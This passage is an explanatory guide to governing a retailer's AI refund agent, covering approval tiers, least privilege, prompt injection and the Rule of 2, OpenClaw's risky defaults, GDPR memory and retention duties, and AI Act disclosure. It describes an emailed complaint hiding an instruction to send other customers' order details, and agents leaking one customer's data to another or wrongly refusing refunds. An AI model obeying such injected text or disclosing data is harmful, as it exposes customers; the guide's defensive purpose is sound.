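Small refunds are the hardest actions to assign to a tier. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need human approval, which would put every refund in the middle tier. But it also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. A threshold is more feasible, because checking all 12,000 of the agent's daily actions at 30 seconds each would take 100 hours of staff time. This argument works only because the possible loss is small. If an action could do serious harm and nobody had time to review it, the retailer should not let the agent perform it.

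A deployer can easily put refusals in the wrong tier, because wrongly refusing a refund costs the retailer nothing at the time. But it costs the customer money and may break consumer law. The deployer should score the harm to everyone affected, not just to itself.

Human approval doesn't make an action reversible. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action that depends on what the tool does and how much a reversal would cost in practice. If a manager approves a £400 refund to a fraudster, the money is just as hard to recover as if the agent had acted alone. Where possible, the retailer should make the action easier to undo, for example by holding larger refunds for an hour.

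### Turning the tiers into limits

A tier has no effect until the retailer builds it into the agent's permissions. The general principle is least privilege, which means giving the agent only the tools and data it needs for its task. IMDA gives the example of a coding assistant that doesn't need a web search tool because it already has up-to-date documentation. The refund agent needs to read orders but not edit them, so its access to the order system should be read-only. It doesn't need the staff directory or the marketing database, so the retailer shouldn't connect it to either.

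Least privilege also applies to how long access lasts. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials for a particular task and system, instead of passwords or keys that last indefinitely. The refund agent could receive a credential that opens one customer's orders and expires when the complaint closes. An attacker who took control of the agent halfway through the lamp complaint could then reach only that customer's orders.

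These permissions have to be assigned to an identity. IMDA advises giving each agent its own identity, which the agent can prove cryptographically, and linking that identity to a person, department or supervising agent that is accountable for the agent. Records should show whether the agent was acting independently or for a named person. If it was acting for someone, it shouldn't have more access than that person has. A separate identity also lets the retailer suspend the agent without locking out an employee.

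Existing identity systems make some of this difficult. IMDA notes that they usually fix permissions in advance, while an agent may need different permissions from one task to the next. They also tend to be designed for one individual per account, which works badly when an agent acts for several people or creates other agents to help it. The refund agent is simple enough to avoid most of these problems.

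A spending cap on each refund does not limit the total. With a cap of £50, a malfunctioning agent could still pay out £50,000 a day across 1,000 complaints, and more if it could pay the same complaint twice. The retailer should therefore allow only one automatic refund per order and set a daily limit on the total. If small refunds normally come to about £15,000 a day, a limit of £20,000 would leave room for a busy day and still stop a malfunctioning agent early.

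Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, describes a similar ceiling in IMDA's framework. Before each monthly payroll run, its human resources director sets the most that the payroll agent can transfer, calculated as base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks each action and blocks anything outside the authorised limits. (Again, this is the company's own account.)

A cap on the amount doesn't control what the money is for. In OpenAI's subscription example, the supplier and the sum might both be within the agent's limits, but nobody gave the agent the job of renewing contracts. The retailer can reduce this problem by designing the payment tool to accept only an order number and an amount, and to always pay the card used for that order, so that the agent can't buy anything with it.

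A sandbox is an isolated environment with restricted access to files, networks and other systems. It is a good place to run code or open a customer's attachment, because a malicious file can do little damage there. But the agent can't issue the refund inside a sandbox, because the refund has to take effect outside it. For actions that must leave the sandbox, the AEPD suggests circuit breakers, which stop the agent automatically when it gets stuck in a loop, opens a large amount of data or otherwise behaves abnormally.

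### Rules in code and rules in the prompt

If the retailer writes "never refund more than £50 without approval" in the agent's instructions, the model will probably follow it almost every time. However, other text also influences the model, and a long task or a persuasive email may outweigh the instruction. If the retailer sets the limit in the payment system instead, the system will reject an unapproved £51 refund regardless of the model's output.

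IMDA therefore prefers limits that the system enforces, especially for riskier actions. If the agent shouldn't use a tool, the deployer should block it rather than just tell the agent to avoid it. If steps must happen in a certain order, the deployer should build that order into the workflow. For instance, the payment tool could stay disabled until the system has recorded a photograph. IMDA adds that prompt instructions tend to vary between users, whereas a company can apply a system rule consistently. OpenAI also calls instructions alone "a weak defense."

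Fixed rules work only when a limit can be written down, which is easy for amounts, recipients and tools. A rule against emails that pressure a customer into dropping a valid claim is much harder to write, because such an email needn't contain any forbidden word. IMDA accepts that a filter that uses a model to check content for problems can be the most effective choice when risks are hard to define in advance. The filter will sometimes be wrong, so IMDA advises adding monitoring or human review wherever a limit is less reliable.

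A deployer can also combine a model's judgement with a fixed rule. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company whose agent fills in security questionnaires, uses a model to check whether each answer addresses the question and is supported by the evidence. A separate set of numerical scores measures similar qualities. If an answer hasn't passed both checks after three attempts, the system stops the agent.

### Prompt injection and the Rule of 2

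System limits matter even more because other people can try to give the agent instructions. In a prompt injection attack, text that the agent reads causes it to follow someone else's instructions. The AEPD calls the attack direct when a person enters the text into the agent, and indirect when the text is hidden in something the agent consults, such as a web page, a PDF or an email. The attack is possible because a language model receives instructions and data together and may confuse them.

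An emailed complaint about a lamp could include an instruction, perhaps in white text on a white background, for the agent to send details of other customers' orders. The agent reads its messages automatically, so no employee would have to open the email or click a link. If the agent copied the instruction into its notes, the instruction could also affect later cases.

Filters can catch some of these attacks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes checking incoming material for text that looks like instructions, and checking the agent's proposed actions against the original request. But the software developer Simon Willison wrote in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that attempts to filter out prompt injection had not proved reliable. In its August 2026 guide, OpenAI still tells companies to assume that whatever an agent reads is untrusted. A sensible deployer will plan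 for an attack that gets past the filter, and ask what the agent could reach afterwards.

The Rule of 2 is a simple way to set these limits. An agent may have any two of the following properties, but not all three: it processes information that nobody controls, it can access sensitive information, and it takes actions automatically. The AEPD presents the rule as a minimum that a deployer must always meet. According to the AEPD, the rule began in browser security in 2021, and several authors have since adapted it to agents.

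The AEPD's example is an agent that replies to emails. It receives messages with no guarantee that they are free of attacks, it has unrestricted access to sensitive information on the user's systems, and it can send replies or rewrite data by itself. The AEPD says that nobody should allow this configuration. The deployer has to give up one of the properties:

- If the agent reads uncontrolled messages and can access sensitive information, a human must supervise any action that has an effect inside or outside the organisation.
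- If the agent can access sensitive information and act automatically, it must only process information whose integrity and security are guaranteed.
- If the agent reads uncontrolled messages and acts automatically, it must have no access to sensitive information or personal data.

The refund agent breaks the rule because it reads strangers' emails, looks up personal data and pays refunds. Even the small automatic refunds in the retailer's first tier break it, since the rule has no exception for small sums. The £50 cap does limit the loss from an attack.

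The retailer has no easy way to comply. If staff had to approve every action, the agent would lose most of its benefit. If staff had to check every incoming email, the process would be nearly as slow, although Stability Solutions, a company based in the US and Singapore, reports in IMDA's framework that its staff do this for an agent that answers questions from the public. The retailer also can't keep the agent away from personal data if the agent has to find the customer's order.

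A better option may be to split the agent in two. One part would read the email without access to any orders or payment tools and produce only a few fixed fields: an order number, a type of fault, and whether there is a photograph. The other part would receive those fields but never the email, and would look up the order and pay. IMDA recommends structured messages like these between agents because they make it harder for unintended instructions to pass from one to another. A hidden instruction could still make the first part report an intact lamp as broken, but a customer can already cause that by lying. Ordinary code should also check that the order belongs to the person complaining. The AEPD doesn't discuss this design, so the retailer can't be certain that the regulator would count the fields as secure input.

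Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), one of the adaptations the AEPD cites, is a little more flexible. If an agent needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires human approval "or another reliable means of validation". Meta would also let an email agent write to trusted recipients without approval. The refund agent's standard confirmations, which go only to the address on the order, might qualify for this exception.

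### What the Rule of 2 leaves out

The Rule of 2 addresses attacks, but an agent can also do harm without being attacked. Meta lists mistakes, hallucinations and excessive privileges among the problems the rule doesn't solve. An agent that reads only trusted data could still refund the wrong order. Meta also warns that a design can satisfy the rule and fail anyway, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

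Following the Rule of 2 leaves other questions under data protection law open. The AEPD says a deployer must also consider whether the agent's information is complete, current and free of bias, whether the agent uses more personal data than it needs, and whether its automated actions involve children or especially sensitive data.

Willison found a problem with the rule even as a defence against attacks. Meta's original diagram labelled each combination of two properties "safe". Willison objected that an agent which reads untrusted material and can change things may do harm without access to private data. An attacker could have it delete files or place hundreds of orders. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk" (Willison, 2025). The new label is more accurate, so an agent with two of the properties still needs spending caps and the other limits.

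### How this step goes wrong

The usual failure is that nobody decides what the agent may do or reach, so it keeps the access it had when someone installed it. The clearest example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people control through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. It came out in November 2025 and spread very quickly. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), published on 14 May, examines how to use it responsibly.

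OpenClaw began as a hobby project and had few security controls at launch. By late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 known vulnerabilities related to it, over 100 rated high and over 10 critical. Its developers had released more than 100 updates by then, and other companies had produced more secure versions. Fixing the vulnerabilities is a matter of software maintenance, but several other risks came from how the program was designed to be set up.

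By default, OpenClaw has the same privileges as the user account that installed it, so unless the user turns on sandboxing, it can open any file that the user can, including stored keys and tokens for other services. In a shared Slack channel, it may accept instructions from anyone present. It also saves its logs in a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart, so evidence of a problem can disappear before anyone looks for it.

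IMDA recommends reversing most of these defaults. A company should run OpenClaw on a separate device or cloud server, give it access only to specific files and applications, and use several agents with narrow roles instead of one that can do everything. Ordinary software containers may not isolate it well enough, because they share parts of the underlying system and an attacker can sometimes break out. The company should also keep the off switch and the logs where the agent can't change them. IMDA accepts that a personal assistant needs broad access to be helpful, but says that accepting the risk should be a deliberate choice, not the result of overlooked settings.

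Permissive defaults are fairly easy to detect. Someone can ask the agent to open a file or use an application that should be off limits, and see whether it succeeds. A permission that nobody can explain is also a warning sign. For example, the refund agent's vendor might deliver it with full access to the retailer's mailbox because that made the demonstration run smoothly, and the access might stay in place for years.

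Borrowed credentials are harder to notice because everything appears to work. If an employee in a hurry connects the agent through their own account, the agent can do whatever the employee can. The AEPD points out that this can happen without anyone sharing a password, because an agent that controls a user's screen and cursor has the same access as the user. The problem may go unnoticed until the records show an employee paying refunds at three in the morning, or until the agent stops working because the employee has left. IMDA proposes creating dedicated accounts for the agent and, where possible, not giving it even those credentials. Instead, the agent sends its request with a placeholder, and a separate service adds the real credential.

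Companies also lose count of their agents. IMDA calls this agent sprawl and recommends issuing every agent identity from one central system. The retailer can check its register against the accounts that connect to its order, email and payment systems. An account missing from the register may belong to an agent that somebody set up for a trial and forgot. A registered agent with no current owner is almost as worrying.

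Some agents arrive when a supplier updates software that a company already uses. MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, restricts such agents to the supplier's own product by default. If the retailer did the same, an agent added to its email software overnight couldn't reach the payment system until someone decided to allow it.

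## Meeting privacy requirements

Limiting what an agent can access limits the personal data it can expose, but data protection law also requires the retailer to know which companies receive its customers' data, justify each use, delete what it no longer needs, and respond to customers who ask to see or correct their data.

The AEPD and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, have both examined these duties for agents in some detail. The ICO published its report on agents in January 2026 and, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*, does not present it as guidance or formal regulatory expectations. Both regulators hold an organisation responsible for personal data no matter how independently its agent acts.

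### Where the data go

The retailer needs a map of every system that receives personal data while the agent works. For ordinary software, the map covers little more than inputs and outputs, but an agent also sends data out in the middle of a task. The AEPD treats each call to an internet service as a partial output, which can reveal personal data without the user or the organisation noticing. For example, if the refund agent searches the web for a lamp's known faults and includes the customer's name and town in the query, it discloses personal data to a search engine, and its email to the customer will not show this.

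The retailer then has to decide whether each service acts as its processor or as a separate controller. The AEPD suggests asking what the relationship would be if the organisation used the same service without an agent, and then checking whether the agent's components add any processing. For the refund agent, the answers are roughly as follows.

| Service | What it handles | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
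| A courier's public page of delivery times | No personal data, and no link to a customer | None |
| The vendor that runs the agent | Orders, emails and notes | Processor |
| The company that runs the model | Whatever text the agent sends it | Processor, usually hired by the vendor |
| An insurer that covers damaged deliveries | Details of a customer's claim | Separate controller |

The legal roles are the same for agents, but keeping an accurate record of who holds them is harder because an agent may call a service that nobody listed. The AEPD recommends a catalogue of approved services, and the system can restrict the agent to those services. It also warns that an agent might accept terms or give consent on someone's behalf just to access a website, creating a legal relationship that nobody chose.

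If the vendor keeps customers' emails to train its models, it would normally become a controller for that use, because it is using them for its own purpose. The retailer should rule this out in the contract, or else find a legal basis for sharing the emails and tell customers about it. The retailer also has to add new recipients and storage periods to its record of processing, and follow the GDPR's rules on international transfers if the model runs outside the EU.

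### Purpose, necessity and legal basis

Open-ended tasks make it harder to comply with purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation must collect personal data for a specific purpose and not reuse them for an incompatible one. The ICO warns in *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its report, that organisations may define purposes broadly enough to cover anything an agent might do. For example, the purpose "customer service" would cover refunds, but arguably also product offers and a ranking of customers by how often they complain. A purpose such as "deciding and paying claims about a customer's own orders" is narrow enough for staff to judge whether a use falls within it.

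Documenting a narrow purpose doesn't stop the agent from finding new uses for data. The refund agent might look through a customer's loyalty-card purchases to judge whether the customer seems honest. The AEPD points out that a controller must tell people about a new purpose before reusing their data for it, which is impossible if the agent chooses the purpose halfway through a complaint. The retailer's only remedy is to block such uses in advance.

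Minimisation, the rule against using more personal data than necessary, is easier to apply to agents. The AEPD gives the example of an organisation that needs to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could download the list, which means processing the data of everyone on it, or ask the organiser about that one employee, which exposes no other guest. It might also use a "zero-knowledge" technique, which confirms a fact without revealing the data behind it. The AEPD deliberately does not specify whether a person or an agent does the checking, because in both cases the result depends on how someone designed the task.

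But a clerk would rarely read ten years of orders to settle a complaint about a lamp, while an agent can do it in seconds. The retailer can't rely on the effort involved to keep the search narrow, so it has to build the limit into the agent's tools. Instead of opening the order history, the agent could call a tool that reports only whether the order is still within the returns period and how many refunds the customer has had in the past year. The AEPD applies the same principle to individual steps. The step that checks an email's grammar doesn't need the recipient's name, and the step that sends the email doesn't need to analyse its content.

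Organisations the ICO consulted disagree about how much data agents should be able to access. Some want wide access from the start, because context improves agents' performance. Others would start with narrow access and widen it once the system has proved reliable. The ICO says an organisation needs a justifiable reason for giving access, and that possible future usefulness isn't one. The gradual approach fits this position better, as long as the retailer checks whether the extra data are necessary as well as whether the agent has behaved well so far.

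The rules on legal basis mostly carry over to agents. The AEPD says that using an agent is not a purpose in itself, so the existing basis still covers the work if the agent uses the same data in the same way as the clerk it replaces. The retailer can process a refund because it has a contract with the customer and duties under consumer law. But keeping past complaints to improve later decisions is additional processing, probably on the basis of legitimate interests. The retailer would have to identify the interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and weigh it against the customers' interests. Necessity will be hard to show if notes without names would work equally well.

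### Sensitive data that nobody supplied

The GDPR prohibits the use of "special categories" of data, such as health, religion and sexual orientation, unless a specific exception applies. An ordinary deployer can usually comply by not asking for this data, but an agent can infer it from other information. For example, the refund agent might see orders for a magnifier, a large-button phone and a very bright lamp, conclude that the customer is losing their sight, and waive the returns deadline. Although this decision helps the customer, the agent has used health data that the customer never provided.

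The ICO therefore expects organisations to assess whether an agent could infer such data while pursuing an ordinary purpose. If it could, they must have a legal basis and a special category exception, and tell people that the agent might make these inferences, or else restrict its ability to make them. Explicit consent is a poor solution for refunds because it requires a genuine choice, which customers don't have if they must agree to health inferences to get their money back.

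Prevention is easier for the retailer. If the agent can access only the order in dispute, it can infer little from it. Customers will still volunteer sensitive details, so the retailer also needs to filter what the agent saves. The AEPD suggests using small language models to check for unnecessary sensitive data between the steps of a task. These models will miss some, which is another reason to keep the agent's notes short.

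### What the agent remembers

The AEPD distinguishes an agent's working memory from its logs. Long-term working memory, which lasts beyond a single task, may hold facts about people, records of past cases and rules the agent has worked out for doing its job. The logs can contain just as much personal data.

An agent can reveal one customer's data to another without any attack. Suppose the refund agent stores a note that Mrs Harris got a full refund after the deadline because she had been in hospital. Months later, Mr Cole also misses the deadline. The agent searches for similar complaints, finds the note, and emails Mr Cole that it recently made an exception for a customer called Harris who was in hospital. The retailer wanted the agent to take every step before that email.

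Someone could also extract the data on purpose. The AEPD describes "model leakage", in which a person asks a series of harmless-looking questions and combines the partial answers into confidential information. A customer might ask what counts as a good excuse, then whether anyone nearby has used it, and then when they did.

Errors also spread through memory. According to the ICO, stakeholders expect an inaccurate item in an agent's memory, whether collected or hallucinated, to affect many decisions. The AEPD adds that an agent's stored output can become its next input, which amplifies any bias. If the refund agent wrongly refuses a refund for a cracked lamp and saves the refusal as a precedent, it becomes more likely to refuse the next such request.

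#### Separation, retention and switching memory off

Separating the agent's memory into compartments is the most important protection. The options range from a single store, where the agent chooses what to use, to a separate compartment for each purpose, case and user. The AEPD leaves the choice to the controller, but the refund agent needs very little shared memory. A note such as "This model often cracks at the base when packed upright" can be shared because it is useful in later complaints and identifies nobody. The retailer could divide the agent's memory as follows.

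| What the agent stores | Where it can be used | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Emails, photographs and working notes | In that complaint only | Once the complaint is closed and the time to challenge the decision has passed |
| The order, amount, reason and date of a refund | In later complaints from the same customer | Once the retailer no longer needs it for accounts or legal claims |
| General lessons without personal data | In every complaint | When the product or policy changes |
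| Logs of the agent's actions | By staff who investigate problems | After a fixed period |

As with the refund limit, the system has to enforce this separation instead of leaving it to the prompt. The AEPD similarly distinguishes between disabling memory storage and telling the agent to disregard what it has stored.

A retention limit only works if it covers every copy of the data. The same email might be stored in the agent's notes, the vendor's logs and the model company's logs. The AEPD advises that a component serving several purposes, such as the model, should keep no record of the content it processes. The full record then belongs in a separate log for each purpose, under the controller's own policies. This suits the retailer, which needs some record to explain the agent's decisions but doesn't need copies in all three places.

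The simplest measure is to switch off long-term memory, which the AEPD notes an organisation can do for particular subtasks. This also stops a malicious instruction in one email from persisting into later cases. Most complaints about lamps are self-contained, so the retailer could reasonably launch with long-term memory off and turn it on only if the results suffer.

The retailer can check the separation with an invented customer. A tester files a complaint that contains a distinctive detail, such as a parrot that knocked over the lamp, and then files similar complaints under other names. If a reply to any of the later complaints mentions the parrot, information from one customer's case is reaching another's.

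### Requests to see, correct or erase data

People keep the same rights over their data when an organisation starts using an agent, and the organisation normally has one month to respond to a request. The AEPD says that both the agent's memory and its logs must be designed to support these rights. The retailer can find an order by its customer number, but an agent's note might refer only to "the woman with the cracked lamp", so the agent should save each note with the customer's identifier.

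Correcting a mistake is often harder than deleting data. The ICO gives the example of a lettings company whose AI agent judges a prospective tenant on incorrect information. If the agent drew on many sources and made its own inferences, the company may be unable to find the original error or trace its effects. The retailer could face the same problem if its refund agent wrongly recorded that a customer had returned an empty box. It would have to correct the note and find every later decision that relied on it. It could find those decisions only if the logs showed which notes the agent had read.

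Erasure has to cover summaries and search indexes as well as the original note, and the vendor and model company have to delete their copies too. The retailer may keep records that the law requires, such as proof of payment. If a supplier has already trained a model on the data, removing the data's influence may be impractical, so a contractual ban on training has to be in place before the agent starts work.

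The retailer can test the process by requesting all the data held about the invented customer with the parrot, asking for that data to be deleted, and then searching each system for anything that remains.

### Decisions without a human

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. The AEPD notes that an agent can automate a lot of work without making any such decision, for example by choosing events that might interest employees and sending them summaries.

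The Court of Justice of the EU read "decision" broadly in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and the lender made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could be left without an explanation, since SCHUFA could deny deciding anything and the lender couldn't explain the score.

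This matters because many agents make recommendations that a person then approves. If the refund agent's vendor scored each customer for likely fraud and the retailer almost always followed the score, the vendor might be making the decision even though a clerk gave the final approval. For the same reason, it is risky for the retailer to rely on approvals that staff give without thinking.

#### Refusing a refund and refusing credit

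Refusing credit is the standard example of a significant decision. The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application among decisions with significant effects. A refusal can stop someone buying a car or force them to borrow at a worse rate.

Wrongly refusing £40 for a lamp does much less damage, and probably wouldn't count as significant in most cases. But a refusal over a £900 fridge could be serious for a customer with no savings. The ICO says that the same type of decision can significantly affect some people but not others, and that an organisation that can't reliably tell them apart should apply the safeguards to everyone. Wrongly refusing a refund also arguably has a legal effect whatever the sum, because consumer law gives the customer a right to the money. However,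 the customer still has that right after the refusal and can enforce it.

The way the system reaches the refusal also matters. The ICO doesn't consider software to be making a decision when it merely applies a rule that a human has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. By that test, code that rejects returns after 60 days doesn't make a decision, but an agent that weighs a customer's story and past claims and concludes that they are lying probably does. If the agent also saves a fraud warning that blocks all the customer's future claims, the effect lasts much longer and starts to resemble that of a bad credit record.

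The retailer has already put refusals in the tier that needs a person's approval, but that takes them outside Article 22 only if the person really makes the decision. There is much less doubt about the recruitment agent, because the ICO treats recruitment without meaningful human involvement as significant.

#### Changes in the UK and the EU

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* reports that the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and aren't retroactive. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, the ICO describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards.

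A UK retailer can therefore automate significant decisions more freely than one in France. It still has to tell people about those decisions, let them contest them and provide a human who can intervene. Stricter conditions apply if a decision uses special category data, and these may be hard to meet if an agent might infer a customer's health from their orders. For a retailer that sells in both markets, designing for the EU rule is probably simplest.

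The UK position isn't final. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) described the ICO's guidance as still a draft in August. A statutory code will follow, and courts will have to take it into account. Linkomies's *ICO updates AI plans for 2026/27* reports that the ICO also intends to clarify how the law applies to agents.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, including Article 22, through a "Digital Omnibus" separate from the one that delayed the AI Act. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text from the Council, which represents member states, appeared to drop the change to Article 22. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the position keeps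 the current definition of personal data, and negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position.

The most contested part concerns legal basis. The privacy campaign group noyb argues in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" for AI companies* that the Council's text would presume an overriding legitimate interest whenever a company uses personal data "in the context of AI". White reports that the Council describes the text more mildly, as clarifying the legal grounds for AI training data and maintaining safeguards. If noyb is right, the retailer could much more easily justify keeping old complaints for its agent. But the proposal isn't law, so the retailer still has to carry out the full balancing test.

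### Information that leaves its setting

An agent can respect its permissions and still share information in a way that most people would object to. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explained why in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). On this view, privacy means that information flows in ways that suit the setting where someone shared it, not that it stays secret. A patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist, but not to pass the same results to the patient's employer, because the recipient and the terms of sharing are different.

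Agents threaten contextual integrity because they connect settings that people keep apart. Once text from an email, an order and an old case is in the model's context, it isn't necessarily marked to show where each part may be sent. The refund agent might need to ask a manufacturer whether a mattress fault is common. If it forwards the customer's whole message, the manufacturer also learns about the customer's bad back. The agent had permission to read the message and to write to the manufacturer, so an access check would not catch the problem. The retailer needs to restrict what information the agent sends to each recipient, for example with a form for manufacturers that has space only for the product and the fault.

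*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, 2025) tested how well agents keep to such limits by simulating realistic tasks on websites and giving the agents potentially sensitive information. An agent passed if it used each piece only when the task required it. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama-3 and Claude were all prone to using sensitive information unnecessarily, though a prompt about privacy reduced this. Those models are now old, so the result doesn't show how often a current agent would fail. The method is still useful because it observes what an agent does in a task instead of asking a model what it knows about privacy.

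CIMemories, a benchmark that Mireshghallah and colleagues published in 2025, tests how models handle personal information held in memory. It gives a model invented user profiles and tasks such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. The benchmark labels whether each fact is appropriate to share for each task, so sharing medical history in a loan application counts as a violation. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used the benchmark to test models after fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. It found that fine-tuning that looks harmless, such as training a model to be more helpful, can weaken the model's ability to tell appropriate sharing from inappropriate sharing.

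*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) does not use the benchmark for its main experiments because many of the benchmark's memories make sense only alongside others and a large part of the released data lacks labels. These problems are a reason for some caution about precise scores from the benchmark.

At the retailer's volume, even if the agent shared one unnecessary detail in only 1% of complaints, it would expose about ten customers a day. Better instructions alone are unlikely to prevent every such disclosure. *GapLeak* (2026), which tested attacks on web agents, found that instructions based on least privilege reduced disclosure only partly, because the agent could still access more sensitive sources.

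### Keeping the impact assessment current

The AEPD says that the type of agent and what the organisation uses it for determine whether the organisation must do the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing. An organisation that already has an assessment for the work the agent takes over should review it. The refund agent is a borderline case, but the retailer would be wise to do an assessment because the agent handles many customers' data and may pick up details about their health.

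The duty needs adapting because an agent's behaviour can change after the assessment, for example if the vendor updates the model overnight. Given what *Privacy Collapse* found, even an update meant to make the agent friendlier is a reason to repeat the privacy tests. The AEPD advises organisations to control when updates go live and to keep a way to return to the previous version. The retailer should also reopen the assessment whenever someone adds a tool, turns on memory or gives the agent a new task.

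An assessment is outdated if the agent has been sending data to a service that isn't listed in it. This is easy to check by comparing the listed services with those in last month's logs.

### Whether the law or the design is at fault

The AI Act's data rules are a good example for critics who think the law doesn't fit agents. Article 10 sets quality standards for the datasets that providers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems. A provider can examine these datasets before release, but an agent also acts on material it finds later. Even if the provider of a recruitment agent carefully checks its training data for bias, the agent could search the web for a candidate and find an article about a criminal with the same name.

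Article 26 partly fills this gap by making the deployer of a high-risk system responsible for ensuring that the system's input data is relevant. However, this duty applies only as far as the deployer controls the input, so it covers less as the agent gains more freedom to choose its sources.

The AEPD places more blame on implementation. It argues that unpredictable behaviour comes from systems that operators don't adequately control and isn't inherent in agents, though it accepts that control gets harder as systems become more complex. The GDPR also avoids the AI Act's weakness, because it covers every use of personal data, not just the preparation of datasets.

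The AEPD also argues that agents can protect privacy. An agent could process sensitive data so that no employee sees them, or remove details that might bias a human reviewer. It could also watch for changes in suppliers' terms of service. In the retailer's case, a clerk currently reads why Mrs Harris was in hospital. An agent could pass on only that she had a valid reason for missing the deadline. These are possibilities and not measured results, and the agent would still have to process the health data lawfully.

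The AEPD's view is largely convincing for the refund agent, which has a narrow task. The retailer can prevent most of the failures described here by giving the agent less data and separate memories. The view is less convincing for a general assistant that manages someone's email, calendar and shopping together. People want such an assistant because it combines information from different parts of their lives, so keeping those parts separate would remove much of its value.

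## Telling people that an agent is acting and what it can do

A customer can read a careful privacy notice and still not realise that software is handling their complaint and can pay them money. The retailer needs to tell customers this separately, and its own staff need a fuller account of the agent. The retailer depends on its vendor to describe what the agent can and can't do. Website operators and other companies that run agents may also want to know what is contacting their systems, but the law requires much less disclosure to them.

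### People the agent writes to

Article 50(1) of the AI Act covers AI systems that interact directly with people, whatever their risk class, so it covers the refund agent. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design these systems so that people know from the first interaction that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the article, but they don't bind the courts. The Commission's official download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), describes them as adopted, whereas the guidelines on high-risk systems are still in draft.

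The Commission says an agent should disclose both that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. Article 50(1) mentions only the first, so a court might not require the second. But disclosing it adds no work for the retailer, because customers need to know which shop is writing to them anyway.

When a vendor can't predict whom its agent will contact, the Commission expects the vendor to build the agent to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be contacting a person, including someone who represents a company. If the refund agent emails a manufacturer about a recurring fault, that email needs a label too. The retailer could easily miss this if the vendor had put the label only in the template for customers.

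No notice is needed when staff properly review the agent's text and send it themselves as the customer's main contact, but a provider can't skip the notice just because a human could have stepped in. The refund agent's refusals fall between these two cases because a clerk approves them but the agent sends them, so the retailer should keep the label on those emails.

Providers can also omit the notice if it is obvious that people are dealing with AI. The Commission limits this exception to cases where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt. Helpdesk chatbots are its example of a case that doesn't qualify, and a fluent email gives the reader even fewer clues that AI is involved.

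For most systems, one prominent notice at the start is enough. But the Commission lists complaints handling among the riskier settings, where people are more easily misled and periodic reminders are probably necessary. The retailer can provide these reminders by putting the label at the top of every email. The agent must also disclose what it is when someone asks or seems confused. If a customer writes "Thanks, hope you get home before the snow", the next reply should correct the misunderstanding.

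The duty belongs to the provider, normally the vendor. But a company that modifies an existing system and launches it under its own name can become the new system's provider, so the retailer should check whether this would apply before rebranding the agent. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, national authorities will do most of the enforcement. For a large company, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

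### A good notice and a poor one

Article 50(1) entitles customers to know that they are dealing with AI, but not what the AI can do. IMDA recommends also telling them which actions and decisions the agent can take, how it uses their data, what they should check themselves, and which human to contact if something goes wrong. If the retailer traded as Brightwell Home, the refund agent's emails could open like this:

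> **An AI agent acting for Brightwell Home wrote this email.** It can read your messages and the order you contacted us about, ask for photographs, and pay small refunds to the card you used. Our staff decide on larger refunds, and only they can refuse a claim. Please check that the order number and amount below are correct. To deal with a person instead, reply PERSON or call the number below. Our privacy notice explains how we use your data.

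A poor version would be:

> Hi, I'm Sophie, your customer care assistant! We use LLMs and other smart technology to give you a better experience. See our terms and conditions for details.

A customer could read the poor version and believe that a woman called Sophie had looked at their photograph. The Commission warns against ambiguous words such as "assistant". It also says it is not enough to name only the underlying technology, or to disclose the use of AI only in the terms and conditions. Even a customer who guessed that Sophie was software wouldn't know that it could pay refunds, or how to reach someone who could overrule it.

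The first sentence of the good version is there to satisfy Article 50(1), and the rest helps customers protect themselves. For example, someone who checks the order number may notice that the agent is refunding the wrong order. The notice leaves out the £50 limit because publishing it would show fraudsters how much they can claim before a person reviews the claim.

The notice has to match the agent's permissions. If someone later lets the agent refuse claims by itself, the notice becomes false. The retailer can test the rest of the notice by posing as a customer with a complaint, asking the agent whether it is human, and replying PERSON to see whether a person answers. It should also check that the notice works with a screen reader, because the Act requires disclosures to meet the accessibility rules that apply to the service.

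### Staff who work with the agent

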